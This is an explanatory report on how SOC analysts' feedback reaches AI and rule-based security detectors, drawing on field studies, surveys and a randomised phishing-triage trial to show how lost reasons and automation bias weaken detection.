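# Feedback Between Analysts and AI in Security Operations, and Its Ethical Oversight

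## How a security operations centre works and where feedback enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others buy the service from a provider that monitors many customers. In both cases, the daily work starts with alerts, which are notices that recorded activity may be an attack. A detector is anything that raises or judges alerts, such as a rule written by an engineer, a statistical model or an AI agent. Analysts go through the alerts, close most of them and investigate the rest.

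Those decisions also change the detectors. When an analyst closes an alert as harmless, an engineer may narrow the rule behind it, or a program may retrain a model on the verdict, and the next similar event may then raise no alert. This improves detection when the verdicts are good and well recorded, but hasty verdicts, or good ones stored without their reasons, can cause the SOC to miss attacks it used to catch.

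Analysts usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the common three-tier arrangement. Tier 1 does triage, deciding whether to close an alert or investigate it further. Tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders.

### One attack, from log record to response

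SOCs rarely let outsiders see their data, but the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, gave researchers access to data from its SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the centre's network alerts over four years and reconstructed one attack almost to the minute.

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an intruder connected to a database server on which one username had no password. Two minutes later, the intruder downloaded three files and began using the server to scan other machines on the internet. The network logs recorded all of this. The SOC's detector was Zeek, an open-source network monitor, running with the SOC's own rules. No rule matched the break-in, but the scanning set off the first alert at 03:44 because the server contacted 250 outside machines within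 five seconds, and another 1,100 alerts followed.

This SOC sends its alerts to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores logs and alerts centrally and displays them to analysts. At 07:11 an analyst recognised what was happening and cut the server off. An hour later outside vendors confirmed that one of the files was malicious. The disposition, the outcome an analyst records when closing an alert, was in effect an escalation to a full incident. By evening the SOC had blocked outside access to the database service on certain servers, and six weeks later it copied the machine for forensic study.

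The same intruder had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier and set off five alerts. Nobody treated the alerts as significant, which is understandable given how many scans the centre receives.

### The return path

After studying this attack, the SOC added a rule to its automatic blocker, which cuts off addresses that trigger certain high-confidence alerts. The new rule covers a type of web login attempt that the captured server had made 1,069 times against outside machines.

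An older case shows the whole feedback loop. An intruder took over a user's account and installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on the centre's servers. No network alert fired, and the SOC learned of the attack by other means. It then wrote rules to detect that behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that when somebody later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, a single alert caught it.

The loop has six stages:

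1. Detect: a detector compares log records with its rule or model and raises an alert.
2. Present: software places the alert in a queue and shows it to an analyst, with some context and perhaps a machine's own verdict.
3. Judge: the analyst decides what the alert means.
4. Record: the analyst enters a disposition, and sometimes a reason.
5. Update: an engineer or an automatic process changes a detector in the light of that record.
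6. Audit: someone checks whether the changed detector still catches attacks, including among the events it no longer flags.

In the mining case, a missed attack led to more alerts, but routine feedback mostly reduces them. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe analysts who periodically review alarms to remove the useless ones. In some SOCs they do this with the customer, who may turn out to be ambivalent about a given warning. The audit is the easiest stage to skip because a detector that has stopped raising alerts gives nobody a reason to complain.

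### Kinds of detector

In a written rule, a person states the condition that should raise an alert. A SOC manager interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described a rule that looks for words common in attacks on databases, including "drop table". One of that SOC's customers sells a piece of furniture by that name, and every sale triggers an alert. The SOC cannot switch the rule off, because real attacks use the same words. Feedback reaches a rule as an edit that an engineer can read and undo. The edit may change a threshold, tighten a condition, or add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a stated circumstance.

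A trained model decides whether to pass an alert on or suppress it by applying patterns found in past examples to the alert's measured features, rather than by checking a readable condition. Analysts' dispositions feed back into the model as labels on new training examples. Retraining adjusts many numerical parameters at once, so it is much harder to say afterwards what the model has stopped detecting.

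Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI in security operations. An agent reads the alert, queries other systems for evidence and writes its conclusion in plain prose. Tim Leehealy, president of Strike48, which sells such agents, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*) that most teams start with one agent, a set of tools and a long prompt instructing it to act like a junior analyst. He said they then find that a single prompt cannot handle all of triage. Feedback can change an agent's behaviour without retraining, through edits to its written instructions or to the notes and past cases it consults.

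Most large SOCs run several detectors in sequence. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish upstream detectors, which generate alerts from raw data, from downstream ones, which filter, rank and group those alerts. Feedback from any downstream stage can travel back to the filters and the upstream rules. A single disposition may therefore alter several detectors, though the analyst who entered it may know of only one.

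### False positives and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues took their title from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, and found in the interviews that "false positive" covered two different things. A false alarm is a detection error in which nothing relevant to security happened. A benign trigger is a correct detection of activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that reports outdated, vulnerable versions of Java works correctly when it fires at a company that has accepted the vulnerability because an old system needs old Java.

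The difference matters for feedback because a false alarm is a reason to repair the rule, while a benign trigger is a reason to leave the rule alone and record that the activity has a legitimate explanation on that machine for now. If the SOC files both under "false positive", an engineer reading the records later may weaken a rule that was working correctly.

Telling them apart takes local knowledge, which analysts often lack. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desk didn't know about it either. At the supercomputing centre, the most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up but not documented.

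The 99% figure is one person's impression, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly at companies that sell monitoring to others. The interviews are good evidence that benign triggers exist and annoy people, but finding out how common they are requires counting them.

### How rare real attacks are

Yang and colleagues did count, at that one centre. From April 2018 to August 2020 its network monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day on average. From December 2020 to July 2022, with better rules, it raised about 24,000. For the later period they sorted the alerts by cause:

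| Cause | Share of alerts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% | 7.1 million |
| Failed attempts at an attack | 27% | 3.9 million |
| Cause not established | 24% | 3.4 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

The automatic blocker dealt with 45% of these. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a SOC of nine people.

The 49% is a minimum, because the researchers and two of the SOC's analysts counted an alert as a benign trigger only when the evidence was clear. It is also partly specific to this SOC. Over a third of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, which another SOC might not count as security alerts, and a similar number came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences. The share for attacks needs even more caution, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from the database break-in described above and the other 13 from two further incidents.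 The SOC therefore detected three attacks in 578 days of data.

Such rarity does strange things to the usual measures of quality. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the detector flags anyway. Suppose 50,000 alerts arrive in a day, 5 of them from attacks, and an AI detector screens them with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

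- attacks flagged: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- harmless alerts flagged: 0.01 × 49,995 ≈ 500
- precision: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 500) ≈ 0.94%

So a detector that sounds excellent gives analysts about 505 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is an attack. Perfect recall would raise precision to only 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Ndichu and colleagues trace the point to Axelsson, who formalised it two decades ago as the base-rate fallacy: when attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false positives.

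The example also shows that a SOC collects plenty of feedback about what to ignore and hardly any about what to catch. If the analysts judge every flagged alert correctly, they will record about 500 of the day's 505 dispositions as "harmless". The detector misses an average of one attack every four days, and analysts will not record a disposition for it unless somebody checks the roughly 49,500 alerts a day that the detector does not flag. A high rate of agreement with the analysts is also weak evidence that the detector works, because a detector that closed all 50,000 alerts would be right 99.99% of the time and still miss every attack.

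Some attacks never produce alerts. Of eleven successful attacks at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022, four were discovered through users or other outside sources rather than the network monitor.

### How many SOCs use AI

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 people working in security operations, conducted by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. It found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's workflow. The other 43% use them informally, often as individuals and with no agreed way of checking the output. In those SOCs, the feedback loop probably breaks because corrections aren't recorded. For example, an analyst who rejects a chatbot's answer and closes the window leaves no record of the correction. In response to a separate question about how they obtain their AI tools, 38%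 of respondents said they use vendors' products without customising them, so the vendor presumably decides what a correction changes.

Other surveys, from organisations without a single product to sell, give a range of figures that depends mostly on the question asked. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations use AI for some cybersecurity purpose, most commonly phishing detection. In SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), a separate survey with security vendors among its sponsors, only 27% of practitioners called their deployment mature production. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*, a professional association's release about its survey of European practitioners, covers the narrowest use and the one closest to the feedback loop. It reports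 that 37% of organisations use AI to automate threat detection and response, up eight percentage points from 2025.

Vendors' own figures are similar or much higher. A survey for Prophet Security, covered in IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026), found that 40% use AI in daily SOC work. Dropzone AI told ITPro, in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, that 39% have it in full production. Strike48 reports that 74% have deployed AI agents, up from 36% in May 2026. Deployment could have doubled in half a year at the current pace, but Strike48 sells agents, and "deployed" can mean a single use case.

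ISC2 (2026), a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 856 professionals who already use AI in their jobs. Over the past year, 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation.

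## What an analyst's correction records and what it loses

Analysts can correct an AI error in several ways, most of which leave the detector little to learn from. A correction here means any analyst action that disagrees with or amends a detector's output, whether or not a system records it. The table lists the usual forms.

| Form of correction | What a system can learn from it | What stays in the analyst's head |
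|---|---|---|
| Closure code | The verdict, in one of a few categories | The reason, and where it stops applying |
| Edited report | Which passages the analyst kept, cut or replaced | Whether an edit fixed an error or suited a taste |
| Deleted recommendation | That the analyst left the action out | Whether the action was wrong, needless or already done |
| Chat message | A specific complaint or a missing fact | How far the fact applies beyond this alert |
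| Rewritten prompt | A general instruction for later alerts | The cases behind it, and the exceptions |
| Silent workaround | At most, that people use the tool less | The whole objection |

### Closure codes

Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM product, requires analysts to classify an incident before closing it. The five options are true positive, benign positive (suspicious but expected), false positive through faulty alert logic, false positive through faulty data, and undetermined. These options separate benign triggers from false alarms, which many SOCs fail to do. But choosing "suspicious but expected" doesn't record who expected the activity, on which machines, or until when. If analysts record those details at all, they do so in a free-text comment.

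Other menus are vaguer. WithSecure's vendor guide *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* tells analysts to choose "false positive" either when the detection was wrong or when the same alert keeps appearing without security relevance, so the label doesn't show which reason applied. The product also automatically closes new alerts that match an earlier false positive, which extends the ambiguity to those alerts.

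Software can distort a classification code after the analyst has chosen it. To save time, Microsoft lets an analyst classify a whole incident, and every alert in the incident receives the same label, including any grouped there by coincidence. In *Defender Sentinel Sync*, a thread on a Microsoft user forum, one user complains that incidents closed as false positives in one tool appear in a linked tool as true positives.

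These codes matter because companies train models on them. In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) describe a model that learns from the grades customers' analysts give to incidents, and they released a million graded incidents as "ground truth". When the grades within an incident differ, their program keeps the majority grade and settles ties as true positive, which removes any disagreement among analysts before training starts.

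### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The other forms of correction are harder to observe, because a researcher needs to see both the AI's draft and what the analyst did with it. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) had access to both for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two doctoral researchers joined a large university's SOC as tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts during about 14 months of fieldwork. Most of their coworkers were students working 10 to 20 hours a week.

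The researchers built a language-model agent, the Companion, around the routine they had learned. It reads a ticket (the SOC's file on an alert), searches the logs, looks up outside addresses in threat databases, traces the device to its owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The Companion can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, so an analyst still closes every ticket and is responsible for the report.

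Experienced colleagues could use it from the end of April 2026. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets up to 31 July. Six analysts appear in the data, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), agreed with its verdict on 72 (67%), and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). The last figure overstates how often analysts accepted the Companion's proposals, because it includes 38 drafts that classified the alert as benign and proposed no action. Analysts deleted the proposal from nearly half of the drafts that made one (34 of 70).

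A system that scored its drafts by how much text survived would miss the deletion of a recommendation. The median similarity between draft and final report was 96.7%. Where analysts had deleted the recommendation, it was still 94.2%, because they had cut only a sentence or two at the end. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machine names as the draft.

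Even a program that detected the deletion could misinterpret it. In two cases, the analyst deleted the recommended action because the account had already been disabled or the traffic already dropped. A model trained only on the deletion would learn that disabling a compromised account was bad advice.

Verdicts have the same problem. On seven tickets, the Companion's draft reported malicious activity and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues judge only one of these a clear error by the Companion, which reported a malware sample as being on the machine when the alert had cited it only as background. In four others, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched a known attack signature. The analysts sensibly closed these tickets as "benign" because nothing had got through, but using that verdict as a training label could teach a model that such traffic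 is harmless even when the firewall lets it in.

The Companion gave an uncertain verdict on 40 tickets. On 26 of them, the analyst deleted the uncertainty and filed the alert as benign. The analysts may well have been right, but the final reports read as firm findings. Anyone who later trains a model on them will get 26 confident labels for cases where the collected evidence was inconclusive.

Analysts mostly did not correct the Companion in conversation, although the researchers had expected them to. Only 17 tickets contain any message after the opening request, including one where the analyst asked for a joke. In these messages, analysts most often asked for raw evidence (six tickets) or a different format (five). Analysts filled gaps in the evidence by hand in their own reports on 12 tickets, but pasted missing data into the chat on only four.

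Analysts explained local circumstances to the Companion on only three tickets. One analyst wrote that everything ending in the university's own domain "is not malicious". That is useful shorthand between colleagues, but storing it as a rule would exempt every university server that an intruder had taken over.

The most consequential correction hardly appeared in the logs. Analysts barely used the Companion for the first four weeks, and only three of the 108 tickets date from that time. It reported its lookups accurately, but as text, which a language model can invent. Analysts were used to attaching screenshots from the original source, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers learned this because they worked in the same room and people told them.

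On 28 May, the software began capturing an image of each page it consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots on 90% of later tickets, and in the last four weeks of measurement they used the Companion for nearly half of the SOC's tickets. Median similarity rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, although the baseline of three tickets is too small to be reliable.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that determine which tools it tries, when it drops a line of inquiry and how it lays out the report. Some systems revise such instructions automatically. This is the only form of correction in which an analyst writes a general instruction in advance. Median similarity was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that ran under an analyst's own prompt and 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original default.

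Much of the gain probably came from drafts that looked the way analysts wanted, rather than from analysts teaching the agent to investigate better. The researchers also wrote a new default prompt that changed only the layout, and the 15 tickets that used it reached 94.2%. The comparison is also loose, because analysts chose their own prompts and the Companion itself changed over the period.

All of this evidence comes from one university SOC, where experienced volunteers chose which tickets to hand over and the people who built the tool also coded the results. The study measures what analysts did with drafts, but it can't show who was right because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The analysts also read the Companion's opinion before giving their own, which makes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, more likely.

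### Fifteen tunnels

Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single rule that detects tunnels offered by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. These tunnels let outsiders reach a computer that has no public address. The rule looks for the pattern of the tunnel's default address, four common words joined by hyphens, which is visible at the start of an otherwise encrypted connection. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into. A sample alert from the study includes the name of one group that does so and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

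The Companion could check the outside address and trace the device, but neither step answers that question. The analysts could answer it because they knew that students run their own devices on this network and that it is ordinary for a student to open a tunnel. Banstola and colleagues describe the Companion's hesitation as a missing prior, the probability a person would assign before looking at the particular case.

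Suppose, for illustration, that the student network has 500 harmless tunnels for every malicious one. A tunnel alert there then has a 1 in 501 chance, or about 0.2%, of being an attack. If the payroll servers, where hardly anyone has a reason to open a tunnel, have one harmless tunnel for every malicious one, the chance there is 50%. The two alerts look the same apart from the machine they come from. Fifteen closures marked "benign" record the outcome but not that the alerts came from the student network, which made that outcome reasonable, so a detector that learns from them may apply the student network's odds to payroll.

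The analysts' knowledge also had limits. Knowing that most tunnel alerts are harmless justifies closing most of them, but it doesn't help analysts identify the rare bad one. If their sense of what is normal comes from earlier closures that nobody checked, every new closure strengthens it. Analysts in the SOC may also have disagreed, since on one ticket an analyst told the Companion to change its report and recommend blocking the tunnel service.

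The tunnel fact isn't really tacit knowledge, although researchers often use that term for this kind of thing. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued, as *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (2026) summarises him, that people often know more than they can state. Any of the analysts could presumably have stated the tunnel fact in one sentence if the software had prompted them.

Much local knowledge may merely be unwritten in this way. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, had five junior analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud through 400 investigations. In 22% of them, the analyst recalled related alerts, typically remarking that this one happens a lot. Analysts searched the SIEM only once to see how often an alert had fired.

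### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

If analysts' knowledge is only unwritten, a SOC can get it by asking them for their reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tried this with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts judged whether six cases from the SOC's past alerts were true or false alarms and explained each judgment in free text. They had 30 minutes and could use their usual tools, but not AI.

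| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic allowed by a firewall rule | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on unstable Wi-Fi | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, or 83%. The paper's headline figure for explanations is 39%, which needs some unpacking. It is 22 correct explanations out of the 57 that accompanied a correct verdict. Measured against all 72 decisions, only 31% had both the right verdict and the right reason. (The case-by-case results add up to 23 correct explanations rather than 22, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

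Some of the unexplained verdicts were probably luck. Nine verdicts were wrong and three were missing, and with only two options, some guesses must also have been right. Others may reflect real skill that the analyst couldn't put into words or explained badly. Moosmann and colleagues raise that last possibility, and five minutes a case leaves little time to write a clear explanation. Seniority didn't help much, and one participant with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning.

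The developer case shows how hard it can be to judge a written reason. The only explanation the researchers accepted was "developer test". One of the three graders, who had no inside access to the SOC, found it too vague, but a grader with that access knew which firewall rule it referred to and accepted it. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to an operating system. That wasn't strictly false, but this SOC wants its analysts to treat such downloads as true alarms because they can hide malicious activity. The analyst's verdict was right, but a detector that learned from the stated reason would start to ignore these downloads.

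Wrong reasons attached to right verdicts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use analysts' comments as training data. They pass any check that looks only at verdicts and cause errors later on different alerts. In this study, 35 of the 57 explanations attached to correct verdicts were wrong or too vague. One SOC and six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rate, and analysts with more time might do much better. But ordinary reports have similar gaps. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), practitioners complain that reports often don't document how the analyst examined alternative explanations, including a false positive.

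Written reasons are still worth having because a colleague can question a bad one, which is impossible with a bare code. But it would be a mistake to feed them to a detector without first checking each one against the logs and testing it on other alerts to see which of those it would also justify dismissing.

### What a correction record should contain

Microsoft has built part of such a check into its Security Alert Triage Agent. An analyst who overrules the agent can write down why. By default, the software keeps this comment for audit only. If the alert concerns email and the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the software turns the comment into a general "lesson", tests it for conflicts with earlier feedback and shows it to the analyst for approval. The stored record holds both verdicts, the original comment, the lesson, its status, the author and the date. An administrator can reject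 a lesson later.

The fields Microsoft lists include no expiry date or measure of confidence. Microsoft also favours sweeping statements in its advice on writing feedback. One recommended example treats any email whose subject requests a billing transaction as phishing, which is clear enough for software to apply but might remain in use after the policy behind it changes. In their survey of the research, Ndichu and colleagues found that the field as a whole still lacks a formal, auditable way to turn analysts' outcomes into changes to detectors without creating blind spots that attackers can exploit.

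A fuller record for one of the university's tunnel alerts might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign trigger |
| Reason | Students often open tunnels from their own devices on this network |
| Evidence | Registration record showing a student-owned laptop; no other alerts from it in 30 days |
| Scope | This rule, on student-owned devices with no other recent alerts; excludes servers and staff machines |
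| Confidence | Moderate: device checked, student not contacted |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 |
| Author | Named analyst, who had seen the AI's "uncertain" verdict |

With this record, a tunnel alert from a payroll server falls outside the scope and goes to a person, as does one from a student's laptop that set off a malware alert last week. An alert in January is also reviewed afresh, because the university may have changed its rules by then. An alert would still be dismissed if an intruder controlled a student's laptop and had set off no other alarm, but a reviewer can at least see from the "moderate" entry that nobody asked the student.

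The scope of an exception deserves the most care because it is so easy to widen. When an analyst creates an exception from a Sentinel incident, Microsoft suggests conditions such as the IP address involved, and notes that the analyst could extend them to an entire subnet (a block of addresses). A single edit can therefore apply a judgement about one machine to hundreds.

The author field matters because some judgements that look human are automated. Santana Mariano (2024), in *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, asked why incidents were closing automatically as "benign positive". A Microsoft representative replied that this happens when the user's actions, such as completing an extra login check, cause the system to dismiss the risk. Without an author field, a training program would count those closures as analysts' verdicts. The field also lets a manager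 track individual analysts, which is a reason to limit who can read it. At the university, managers had no access to the Companion's logs.

Recording corrections in full takes time. The two heaviest users of the Companion closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and the third took 20.6. From these times and the analysts' own estimates of manual work, Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50%, a rough figure because nobody timed the manual work. If a full record took two minutes, it would add 20% to the first analyst's median and 26% to the second's. At that rate, a SOC that handles 500 alerts a day would spend nearly 17 hours a day on records, the work of about two full-time people.

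Tired analysts would probably not keep filling in a form with seven compulsory boxes properly, and would soon enter stock phrases such as "known benign, see previous". Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* describes a study in which the notes of analysts working without AI shrank by 27% and the completeness of their investigations fell by 29%. The article promotes AI analysts, so its numbers should be treated with some caution, but the pattern is plausible.

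Software can fill in much of the record, including the author, the date, the AI's verdict and which logs the analyst opened. The analyst still has to write the reason, the scope and the expiry date, and judge the confidence. Kersten and colleagues built a tool that fetched routine information and reminded analysts what to look for. The four analysts who used it examined related alerts in all 20 of their attack investigations, compared with half of such investigations without the tool. The median number of actions per attack alert fell from 8 to 5.5.

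A SOC could also reserve the full record for corrections that will change how it treats later alerts. At the university, the analyst's verdict differed from the Companion's on 36 of the 108 tickets, and 15 of those were the tunnel alerts. If all 15 came from students' devices, one record could cover them, leaving 22 records to write in three months. At two minutes each, they would take 44 minutes, compared with more than three and a half hours for all 108 tickets. But analysts sometimes agree with an AI when it is wrong, and a SOC that asks for reasons only when they disagree will have no reasons to review in those cases.

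## How the machine's opinion changes the analyst's verdict

When an analyst agrees with an AI detector, the record doesn't show why. The analyst may have examined the alert and reached the same conclusion, or read the AI's conclusion and seen no reason to object. Their agreement is good evidence that the AI was right only if they would probably have disagreed with a wrong conclusion.

Survey researchers call it dependent verification when a person checks the code that somebody else has given to a survey answer, because the checker sees the proposed code before judging it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI suggestions. Accepting a suggestion takes less effort than working out an answer, and people tend to trust a source they like. They also assume that a suggestion follows some logic, even when it is wrong.

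Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and found that their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance on language models.

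### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence from security work comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious, and Bono paid them according to their speed and accuracy. He assigned them at random to three arms:

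- Control (52 analysts): emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 analysts): the agent's verdict and a short rationale for each email, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue.
- Blind (59 analysts): the same order as the Aware arm, but no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono introduced some errors. He changed the agent's verdict on ten malicious emails to "non-malicious" and gave each a rationale suited to a similar harmless email. He did the reverse for five harmless emails. Every analyst's queue then contained four malicious emails that the agent had flagged, one that it had wrongly cleared, 19 harmless emails that it had cleared and one that it had wrongly flagged. Bono told the Aware analysts that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its harmless verdicts about 95%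 correct, which was true of each queue.

In the trial, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives per minute as those without it. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that the SOC closes, unread, every email the agent judges harmless. Bono calls this way of closing emails the "resolve-benign" protocol, and Microsoft's product used it at the time of the trial. The Aware analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards what they would have achieved on the flagged ones alone.

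When the agent has 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the productivity gain falls to 3.1 times. That is still large, but 83% of it comes from analysts not reading the emails the agent cleared, and only 17% comes from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Because the Aware analysts read everything, the trial also shows how the agent's opinion changed theirs:

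| Email and agent's verdict | Outcome measured | Aware | Control | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | Analyst caught it | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analyst cleared it | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Analyst missed it | 46% | 17% | Yes |

The controls never saw the agent's verdicts and, as expected, missed attacks at about the same rate whether the agent had flagged them (18%) or cleared them (17%). The Aware analysts missed 12% of the attacks the agent had flagged and 46% of those it had cleared, so their mistakes had started to coincide with the agent's.

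Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They spent 53% more time than the controls on malicious emails, which suggests that they were investigating. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the comparison is between just 56 answers and 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more, which does not rule out a substantial effect.

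The usual summary measures would not show the problem with wrongly cleared attacks. By the rates in the table, the average Aware analyst judged about 20.9 of the 25 emails correctly, compared with 17.0 for the average control, and both caught about 4.1 of the five attacks. A manager who looked only at those totals would conclude that showing the verdict did no harm, even though it made analysts much less likely to correct the agent's most serious mistakes.

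### How missed attacks return as confirmation

Suppose the agent wrongly clears 100 attacks, along with 1,900 harmless emails that it clears correctly. These are the proportions in the trial. Its results imply the following feedback:

| Who judges the cleared emails | Attacks corrected | Attacks left as harmless | Harmless emails wrongly called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who haven't seen the verdict | 83 | 17 | 665 |
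| Analysts who have seen the verdict | 54 | 46 | 266 |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Showing the verdict therefore reduces the number of corrections from 83 to 54. It also adds an analyst's name to 46 of the agent's mistakes. If the SOC later retrains the agent on these records, each of the 46 will look like a case where a person checked the agent and found it right.

The last column, however, shows that analysts who hadn't seen the agent's verdict caught more attacks partly because they were more willing to call anything malicious. Only 11% of their objections to cleared emails would be right, compared with 17% for analysts who had seen it. To use these analysts' 83 correct objections, a SOC would have to separate them from 665 false ones. Seeing the verdict seems to have made analysts more reluctant to object in general, which meant fewer false objections to harmless emails but more missed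 attacks.

People's tendency to agree with a model's suggestions can also inflate its measured quality. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions by theme. Five workers labelled each quotation, and the researchers treated the majority's labels as correct. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against those of workers who had seen no suggestions. The same labels scored 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

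Majority voting didn't stop GPT-4's suggestions from swaying the results, because all five workers had seen the same suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, so the workers who followed GPT-4 weren't necessarily wrong, and trained analysts may be harder to sway. A SOC alert usually does have a right answer, but the SOC rarely learns it independently. If the SOC measures its AI by how often analysts agree with it, the score could rise when the AI becomes more persuasive, even if it detects no more attacks.

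Analysts can also become less likely to reject the AI's output when correcting it takes extra work. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The effect was small, and overall accuracy didn't suffer because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But a SOC that requires a reason, a scope and an expiry date only from analysts who disagree with the AI makes agreement quicker. It could reduce that incentive by asking for the same details on a random sample of agreements.

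### Closing cleared mail or asking for a blind verdict

Bono concludes from the 46% that analysts shouldn't see the emails the agent has cleared. They mostly agree with the agent, so he thinks their review takes significant time for minimal benefit.

The trial's timings support his point about analysts' time. The paper labels them as seconds, but they only add up as minutes. Aware analysts took about 2.8 minutes to check a malicious email and 1.8 to check a harmless one. At those speeds, they would find an attack about every four minutes when checking flagged emails, but only every 67 minutes when checking cleared ones. With a better agent that wrongly cleared one attack in every 1,000 cleared emails, finding one would take about 56 hours. A SOC that is short of analysts therefore has good reason to spend their time on work other than checking cleared emails.

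But the benefit is larger than "minimal" suggests. Even under the agent's influence, analysts caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared. At the trial's error rates, closing the emails the agent cleared without reading them would reduce the share of all attacks caught from about 81% to 70%. Bono compares the 70% with the controls' 79% and reports no significant loss of recall, with an estimated drop of four points after adjusting for experience. A trial of this size can easily miss a real loss, and his own example of an acceptable range was three points either way. The agent would also get no corrections on the emails closed unread.

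Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and had already built the product to close cleared mail. He deserves credit for publishing the unflattering 46%, and nothing suggests the figure is wrong. But the same result supports a different recommendation, which is to get the analyst's verdict before showing the agent's.

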